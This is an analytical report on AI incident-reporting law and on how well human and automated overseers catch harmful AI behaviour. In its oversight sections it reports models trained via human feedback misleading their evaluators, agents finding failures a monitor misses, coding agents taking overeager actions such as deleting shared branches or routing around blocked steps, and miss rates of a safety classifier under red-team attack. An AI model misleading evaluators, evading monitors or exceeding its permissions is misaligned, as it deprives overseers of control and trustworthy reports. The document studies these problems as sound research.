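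The 2026 amendments also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI systems in very large online platforms. If such a system is high-risk, the provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. A deployer stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. An employer that uses a model developer's own recruitment tool would therefore notify a national authority, while the developer would report the same incident to the AI Office. Each office would have only part of the information until the two shared their reports.

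### What users and affected people may do

The AI Act doesn't require people who use a chatbot for private purposes to report anything. They aren't deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. This right is open to users, affected third parties and outside researchers. For systems under the AI Office's authority, the amended Act allows the Office to use its investigative powers after such a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

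However, Article 85 covers only infringements of the Act. A chatbot can give a harmful answer without its developer having broken any rule, and the mother with the fever syrup has no way of knowing whether the developer broke one. The authority could act as the forum that Bovens thinks accountability needs, but it isn't obliged to investigate her case or to tell the developer about it.

Affected people may not know they have something to complain about. Article 26(11) helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. A rejected job applicant would then know that AI was involved. The duty doesn't cover Annex I products, so a patient treated with the help of an AI medical device has no such right under this provision.

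### American law

No federal statute in the United States requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour. The broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026 that a company has to disclose an AI incident only when the incident triggers another law. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain personal data. A developer may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if there is no breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer.

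California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

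The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

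A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Unusually, the fourth item on the list applies even if nobody has been harmed. It has no direct counterpart in EU law and would cover some control incidents that the Article 3(49) definition misses.

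SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. An employee, a customer or a hacked company could use it without going through the developer. But ordinary users will rarely have evidence of such an incident. The statute places no reporting duty on deployers, and of the four positions on who should detect and report harmful behaviour, it is closest to developer-first.

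New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to report but shortens the period to 72 hours after they determine that a safety incident has occurred. The shorter deadline gives the state more time to warn others, but developers will know less when they report, and they may be tempted to take longer to decide that an incident has occurred.

At the federal level, the AI Incident Reporting Act is still a bill. CNA describes pending legislation that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Until Congress passes such a law, federal officials who want this information have to rely on other powers or on cooperation.

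In October 2026 the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but such a demand legally binds a private company only if a statute or contract gives it force. There was no general federal disclosure law when CNA surveyed the field a few weeks earlier. Companies may still comply with government demands. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the government used an export-control directive in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and how the company then withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. OpenAI delayed a release the same month under voluntary agreements. The executive can evidently put pressure on developers without a reporting statute, but developers then don't know in advance what they must report and to whom.

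Perez also points out that American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to halt a system. Of the forty instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. The EU is therefore rather unusual in requiring deployers, who can switch a system off fastest, to suspend it when it poses a risk.

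### One overdose under four sets of circumstances

The distance between these rules is easiest to see with a single harm. Suppose it is October 2028, and a children's hospital in Ireland uses a newly designed dosing tool that counts as a high-risk medical device. On Monday morning the tool returns a volume that suits the weaker fever syrup. A nurse gives the stronger one, and the child ends up in intensive care. By noon the hospital's pharmacist has traced the error to the tool. (The case is invented, and it assumes that the Commission has kept the 24-hour limit.)

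The hospital has until noon on Tuesday to tell the provider, and then the distributor and the authority. It must also stop using the tool if the same thing could happen again to staff who follow the instructions. If the provider hasn't answered by noon on Wednesday, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The provider has to report the overdose under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, because Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits the Act's reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The Regulation allows at most ten days for an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, so the report, counting from Tuesday, is due by Friday of the following week. The 15-day deadline in Article 73, the AI Act's best known, doesn't apply, though many people would consider this injury a typical case for it. The Commission's draft still has a blank space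 where an example of this exception should go. Article 26(5) has no matching exception, so the hospital apparently still has to give notice under the AI Act, though its notice and the provider's report may go to the same agency.

Suppose the child's mother gets the same wrong volume at home, from a general chatbot on a developer's own website. She has no duty to tell anyone, and there is no deployer between her and the developer. The chatbot isn't high-risk, so Articles 26, 72 and 73 don't apply. If the underlying model has systemic risk, the developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and under the Code it has 15 days to report serious harm to health. But that period starts only when the developer learns of the harm, and neither the mother nor the doctor who treats the child has to inform the developer. If the mother doesn't press the feedback button, the developer may never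 find out. She could complain to the AI Office under Article 85 if she had grounds to think the developer had broken the Act, but a wrong answer alone probably isn't enough.

In California, SB 53 doesn't require the hospital or the developer of the model behind the dosing tool to report the wrong dose. The error isn't loss of control, theft of weights or deception of the developer. One injured child is far below the catastrophic threshold, and even sixty wouldn't qualify, because bad medical advice isn't among the kinds of conduct that count. If the tool is a medical device, federal rules require the hospital to report the serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days. No such rule covers the Californian mother who used a general chatbot, and her case falls outside the state's public channel, which is for critical safety incidents.

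The result would be different if the hospital ran an appointment-booking agent that began changing prescriptions. The developer might then have to treat the same injury to the child as loss of control over its model. If so, it would have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if other patients were in imminent danger. California's lawmakers were trying to catch dangerous loss of control, and they left everyday errors to older laws on devices, consumer protection and negligence.

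In all four situations, the legal duties depend on someone having already noticed the harm. The law requires the most when a trained professional uses the system to care for a patient, and the least when a parent uses a chatbot alone. That is a fair way to share the burden, but it means that the developer of a general chatbot relies on voluntary reports to learn of harms that can't be seen in its own logs.

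### Other jurisdictions

Most countries have to govern models that foreign companies built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments have done. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China, where developers train the most capable models. The team read laws, guidance, strategies and draft laws in the original and separately recorded each provision on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in one of these areas. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

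Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models. That finding covers testing, not incident reporting. For reporting, Schwab and colleagues found that governments mostly rely on channels from older regimes, so the duties fall on the parties those regimes already covered, such as deployers, online platforms and supervised firms.

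The share of binding provisions, 22%, is low partly because the sample includes strategies and draft laws, which can't bind anyone. Counting provisions also gives a trivial duty the same weight as a demanding one. The finding about where the duties fall is more informative, but it may not support putting deployers first, since these governments may have chosen deployers simply because they can regulate them. Schwab and colleagues observe that each government in their sample has to deal with models from companies that it "cannot license or tax". A hospital in such a country might promptly report an overdose to its health regulator, but the report might never reach the developer abroad, the only party able to correct the model.

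Schwab and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of the Californian and EU rules, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. They found the same gaps across their own sample. Most of these laws would not require anyone to report an AI answer that made a thousand children slightly ill. Kenya and Nigeria have no frontier developer, but they are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample for the companies that build the models.

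## Experiments on whether human overseers catch harmful behaviour

EU law requires hospitals to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and many AI agents prompt their users to approve actions. Both arrangements rely on people noticing when an AI system goes wrong. Since at least 2017, researchers have been testing whether they do, first with video games and more recently with coding agents.

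### A person who blocks the agent's moves

The case for human oversight is strongest for agents that learn by reinforcement, because without prior knowledge they learn to avoid a disastrous action only after trying it, or a similar one, and receiving a low score. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argued in *Trial without Error* (2017) that human oversight was at the time the only way to avoid every accident in complex real-world settings. They tested whether a person could prevent all "catastrophes" while an agent learned to play three Atari games.

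Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The game ran slowly, and the overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed move before the move took effect. If the move was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The computer recorded each proposed move and whether the overseer had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and used these records to train a second program, the Blocker, to predict which moves the overseer would have blocked. They set it to block in doubtful cases, since they cared much more about missed catastrophes than about needless interruptions. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

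In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, while agents overseen by the human and then the Blocker caused none. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight reduced the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate deaths.

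Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can score more points there by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early Blocker kept deaths low for about 16 million frames. Then the agent, exploring at random, found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. When a fault raises an agent's score, training tends to favour the versions of it that the monitor misses, so somebody has to keep checking the monitor.

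Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents without blocking their actions, but those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's continued learning overwrote what it had learned from earlier penalties, so it repeated the mistake every so often. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a monitor for as long as it runs.

### How much human time this takes

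The time an overseer must spend is the product of the time needed to judge one move, the average number of moves for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one move in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

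The same arithmetic applies to the invented chatbot with one harmful conversation in 10,000. To find 120 harmful conversations, a reviewer would have to read 1.2 million. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Finding each remaining fault takes more reviewing as a system's behaviour improves.

A developer could do this work once for all its customers, because the Blocker trained on one Pong agent also worked on others, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A user watching a single agent could not reuse the work in this way. The overseers' task was unusually easy, however. The researchers chose only catastrophes that could be prevented by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game, nor any specialist knowledge such as whether a dose was right.

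Robotics researchers have continued to move this work from people to programs. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which a learned program decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. In most earlier systems a human operator had to do all three, but in this one a person serves only as a safety backup.

### How human judgements become a training signal

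People can also judge an agent's behaviour after the event, and developers can train on those judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this with very little human time. Contractors watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to score each moment of a clip so that the preferred clips had higher totals. The agent trained on the predicted scores while the contractors kept comparing new clips.

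If the predictor gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and their choices were used to train a predictor that scores the clips. If the predictor gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training changes the predictor until that clip has the higher score. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

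This method can teach behaviour that people recognise but couldn't demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But the agent gets its reward for predicted approval, deserved or not, so it can learn its raters' bad preferences, as the clinic chatbot did with direct numbers.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but mistakes that all the raters share do not. The researchers also found that collecting new judgements throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor. New judgements can correct the predictor's errors about what people prefer, but not the raters' own mistakes.

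### Does this training make errors harder to see?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

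For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after the reinforcement training, without knowing which was which. The question-answering model went through two versions of the training. In one, the scorer had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and in the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. The training hardly made any of the models more accurate, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often and became worse at judging them:

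| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scorer | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general scorer | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators did not put in less effort. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

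Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The scorer didn't see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scorer could only reward arguments that sounded right.

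The critics repaired these problems for the general scorer and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the score no longer improved while accuracy fell. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut, and the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the effect there.

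In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that developers with less computing power commonly cut long texts, and that real raters often have no time to check a long article either. They maintained that the effect was unintended.

The critics seem right that the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It also used small models from 2023. But its measurements of people still show that evaluators can get much worse at judging answers when a model has trained on approval from a scorer that can't check the facts. Many chatbot users can't check them either. The mother with the fever syrup might well have given the answer a thumbs-up. The critics themselves accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. A developer that relies on such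 ratings to find faults will tend to miss the ones its users can't see, and training on the ratings may make those faults more common.

### Supervising coding agents and web agents

Wen's evaluators judged finished answers, whereas users of agents usually give an instruction, watch some of the work and decide whether to accept it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people working this way with a coding agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's program was correct; in two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail; and in two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

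Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed 28 of the 71 (39%) that did not. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they had no reason to report a problem.

Most participants tried to check the agent's work. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. Of the 71 attempts, 65 included some check beyond the required one, but only 40 included a check of something specific to the task. In 35 the check produced evidence of the defect, in 30 the participant understood the evidence, and in 26 the participant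 then fixed the program. In two other attempts, participants fixed the program by other routes, such as editing the code by hand. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came at the step of working out what might be wrong.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the people tested.

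An employer would find it difficult to tell from the outside whether such oversight is working. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successful attempts from failures. Participants who found the defect took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so a log full of clicks and test runs would be poor evidence that a hospital's staff were really overseeing a system.

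Supervision looks better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. This was mainly because they were cautious and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them well but left many tasks unfinished.

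The screen design affected what participants saw. A common layout shows the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Supervisors also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page, so they could easily miss something the agent had skipped, such as an unread condition further down.

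A much larger but weaker set of data comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's maker reports that players missed about a third of the dangerous commands, based on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players chose to take part and had none of their own files at risk, so the figure can't be applied to real work. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an approval button stops nearly all dangerous commands.

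People's estimates of what they would notice aren't a good substitute for such tests. In the user study in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a given agent failure rated it as more noticeable than those who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people can only report experiencing failures they noticed, so their ratings leave out the ones they missed.

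### Automation bias and Green's objection to oversight rules

One explanation for these misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues review research since the 1980s in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less and left them less able to intervene when it failed.

Dissanayake and colleagues' own experiment contains a small sign of how quickly attention might fade. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits the account of one of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed beforehand, who reported checking the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing well.

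A test that isolates automation bias would compare people who are given a machine's answer with people who do the same task alone. Neither Wen nor Dissanayake included the second group, so their results don't show how many misses came from deference to the machine and how many from the difficulty of the task. Three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words, whoever wrote the argument.

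Many governments have nevertheless written rules that depend on human overseers. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks these rules not only fail to help but also do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the official who reviews each decision, which creates a false sense of security. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the algorithm, and the official may be blamed for failures they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard, so that the burden falls more on the organisation than on the individual overseer.

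A defender of oversight rules could reply that human supervision sometimes works, as it did with dark patterns, and that it can improve. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of this. A defender could also argue that removing the overseer doesn't improve a faulty algorithm and leaves nobody able to stop it when it goes wrong.

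These replies support keeping a person who can intervene, but they don't address the objection that the rule makes a bad system look acceptable. The EU's Article 26, for example, requires competent, trained overseers with authority but no evidence that they catch anything. Deployers could collect such evidence much as the experimenters did. A hospital could plant known errors in a practice copy of its dosing tool, count how many its nurses catch, and stop relying on their review for the kinds of error they usually miss. This form of institutional oversight would put the duty on the deployer's managers instead of its nurses.

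### Ordinary users as auditors

The experiments on supervision ask people to catch faults one at a time. If users have the means to compare many outputs, they can instead carry out an algorithm audit, in which they query a system repeatedly and draw conclusions from the pattern of its answers. In 2022, Lam and colleagues introduced "end-user audits", which people without technical training lead themselves. According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), they showed that community members can investigate a whole system if they have tools that help them form hypotheses, collect evidence and communicate their findings. This removes one of users' main handicaps, that they normally see only their own conversations.

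Users may also know what to look for when experts don't. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites earlier research in which expert audits missed serious problems that everyday users quickly found after release. Some experts lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and some harms arose only when people used the system in ways the experts hadn't expected. In *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), Shen and colleagues found the same strength in case studies of users who investigated systems on their own initiative.

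*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) mentions cases in which users' joint investigations led major technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

This evidence shows that users can find faults that experts have missed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do. Researchers tend to choose cases where users found something, and a case study doesn't count the suspicions that came to nothing or the faults that nobody noticed. The choice of users also matters. Companies that want user audits often recruit people through crowdwork platforms, where strangers do small paid tasks, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that this may not give the best results. A random crowdworker may know no more than the company's own experts about the people a system is harming.

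The audit findings are compatible with the low catch rates for coding agents. A person who belongs to a group that a system insults can recognise the insult without knowing how the system works, but a person has to think of testing for the missing refund to find it. Users are therefore probably better at detecting harms they can recognise from their own lives than errors in work they delegated because they couldn't, or didn't want to, do it themselves.

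### What a session in a laboratory leaves out

Four of the six programs in Dissanayake's experiment started with a defect, and two of those defects were silent. Agents in everyday use may be wrong far less often. Nobody knows whether people who fix 39% of silent defects under these conditions would do as well if only one task in 300 had one, though they would probably do worse if attention fades after a single success.

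Other differences could make the laboratory figures too low. Participants worked on code they had never seen and would never use, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious ones would get more checking. At work, colleagues and further tests may also catch what the first person misses.

Overseers also have more to check in practice than in the experiment. *Looks Fine to Me* gave participants one small function at a time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Nobody can read that much code as carefully as the successful participants read a single function. The same paper cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend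 it without the agent, most of the advantage had gone. If this loss of understanding builds up over months, overseers will become less able to spot errors just as they have more to check, but a session of six tasks can't show whether it does.

In the survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents wanted to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. But their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers begin their oversight while configuring the agent and planning the work. An experiment that starts when the agent delivers its program therefore does not measure the problems they have already prevented.

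The coding experiment also did not include a reporting step. A participant who found a defect repaired it and went on to the next task. A programmer at work would probably do the same, and the agent's developer would learn of the defect only if it could see the correction in its own logs.

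## Records of everyday use: approvals, user reports and incident databases

Developers' logs, user reports and public collections of incidents come from people doing their own work, so they are more realistic than experiments. But because nobody planted the errors, these records usually can't show how many errors people missed.

### How often people approve, interrupt or switch to automatic approval

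Anthropic has published several sets of figures on Claude Code, its coding agent. Under the original default setting, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can approve or refuse each request, interrupt the agent while it works, write a rule that always allows certain commands, or turn the requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new users with more experienced ones. As Blockchain News reports, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

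The two trends are consistent. A user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run without approving each command, she has to interrupt to stop it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes this as a change from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed. We can't tell from the logs whether users intervene when needed, because the logs record interruptions but not the harmful actions that nobody interrupted. People also interrupt for harmless reasons, such as remembering something they forgot to mention.

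Experience may explain only part of the change. The automatic approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also raises the possibility that some users simply adjust the settings to their preferences once they know the product.

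According to Anthropic, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and by early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. A user who comes back after 45 minutes has far more work to check at once than one who watches each step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off. Some 62% of users have turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule allowing some of these commands, and many of the rules cover programs that can do nearly anything. A bank whose programmers use such an agent therefore can't assume they approve each step just because the default settings once required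 approval.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. They may, but the 97% figure doesn't establish this because, as Anthropic notes, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests to approve a command, and two of the commands are dangerous. The first user reads every request and refuses both dangerous commands, along with 28 harmless ones because she would rather do those jobs another way. The second refuses 30 commands at random without reading any. Both users have an approval rate of 97%, but the second has only about a 6% chance of catching at least one dangerous command.

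Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they check plans more carefully than single commands. But part of the gap must arise because a plan can be unsuitable in many ways, while users rarely have a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

Planting a dangerous command gives better evidence, because the researchers know it should be refused. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, changing the text of one permission request in each coding session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people gradually stop reading the requests.

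The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, since they weren't working on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was testing for. Players in scalex.dev's browser game, who knew they were looking for dangerous commands, caught about two-thirds of them. The tasks differed, but people are probably much better at catching threats when they expect them, and most people at work don't expect any.

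All these figures except the game's are the developer's data about its own product, and outsiders can't recalculate the approval rates. Anthropic published the August figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. It also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Among business customers who adopted the new setting, users completed about 25% more proposed code changes. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic has been fairly open about the automated check's errors.

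### How often the automated check is wrong

In the new setting, called auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. The second model first makes a quick decision and blocks anything doubtful, then reconsiders only what it blocked, reasoning step by step.

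Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates from tests in early 2026:

| | Harmless actions it blocked (10,000 from employees' real use) | Real overeager actions it missed (52) | Artificial data leaks it missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such events. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent deleted branches on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep.

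In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user knows whether she consented, so she could have caught these errors if she had read the request.

The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the check may miss a larger share of those.

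Auto mode still did much better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943. For this kind of obvious danger, a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to the automated check. The results are weak evidence of how much a careful reviewer would add, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

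The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

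Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, helped improve the check by attacking it with artificial examples and sharing some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic made changes, the check missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and it also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Auto mode also means that the user may not learn about a near miss, because when the check blocks an action, the agent often finds another way without asking. It has to ask the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Each block may record a near miss without anyone having to write a report, although some will be false alarms. These records can improve safety beyond the session only if someone reads them.

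### What a feedback button can tell a developer

The usual feedback button is a thumbs-down beside a chatbot's answer, sometimes with a list of complaints and a box for comments. It records that a user disliked the answer, but not what they meant by their question or what happened after they followed the advice, unless they write a comment. The mother with the fever syrup would also have to press it after the child fell ill, when she might no longer have the conversation open.

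A longer form can collect these details, but investigators also need the developer's and deployer's records. For agents, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's actions and changes to its permissions among these records. A good form would probably attach the conversation automatically, with the user's consent, so she would only need to add what she alone knows, such as which bottle was in the cupboard.

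Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms, especially those spread thinly across many people, will come to light only if affected people report them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This shows that monitors can miss a great deal, but the figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users contribute, because those reporting may include the companies' own engineers and a cloud service can fail without any harmful AI behaviour.

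Companies can count reports as easily as approvals, but they don't necessarily publish the numbers. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic asks users to report the check's mistakes, but it doesn't give the number of reports or explain how staff handle them. The August announcement has detailed figures on approvals, refusals and settings but none on complaints. To tell whether a reporting channel works, outsiders would need to know how many reports arrive, how many a person reads and how many lead to a correction. Developers may also use ratings as training data, which can make a system worse, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

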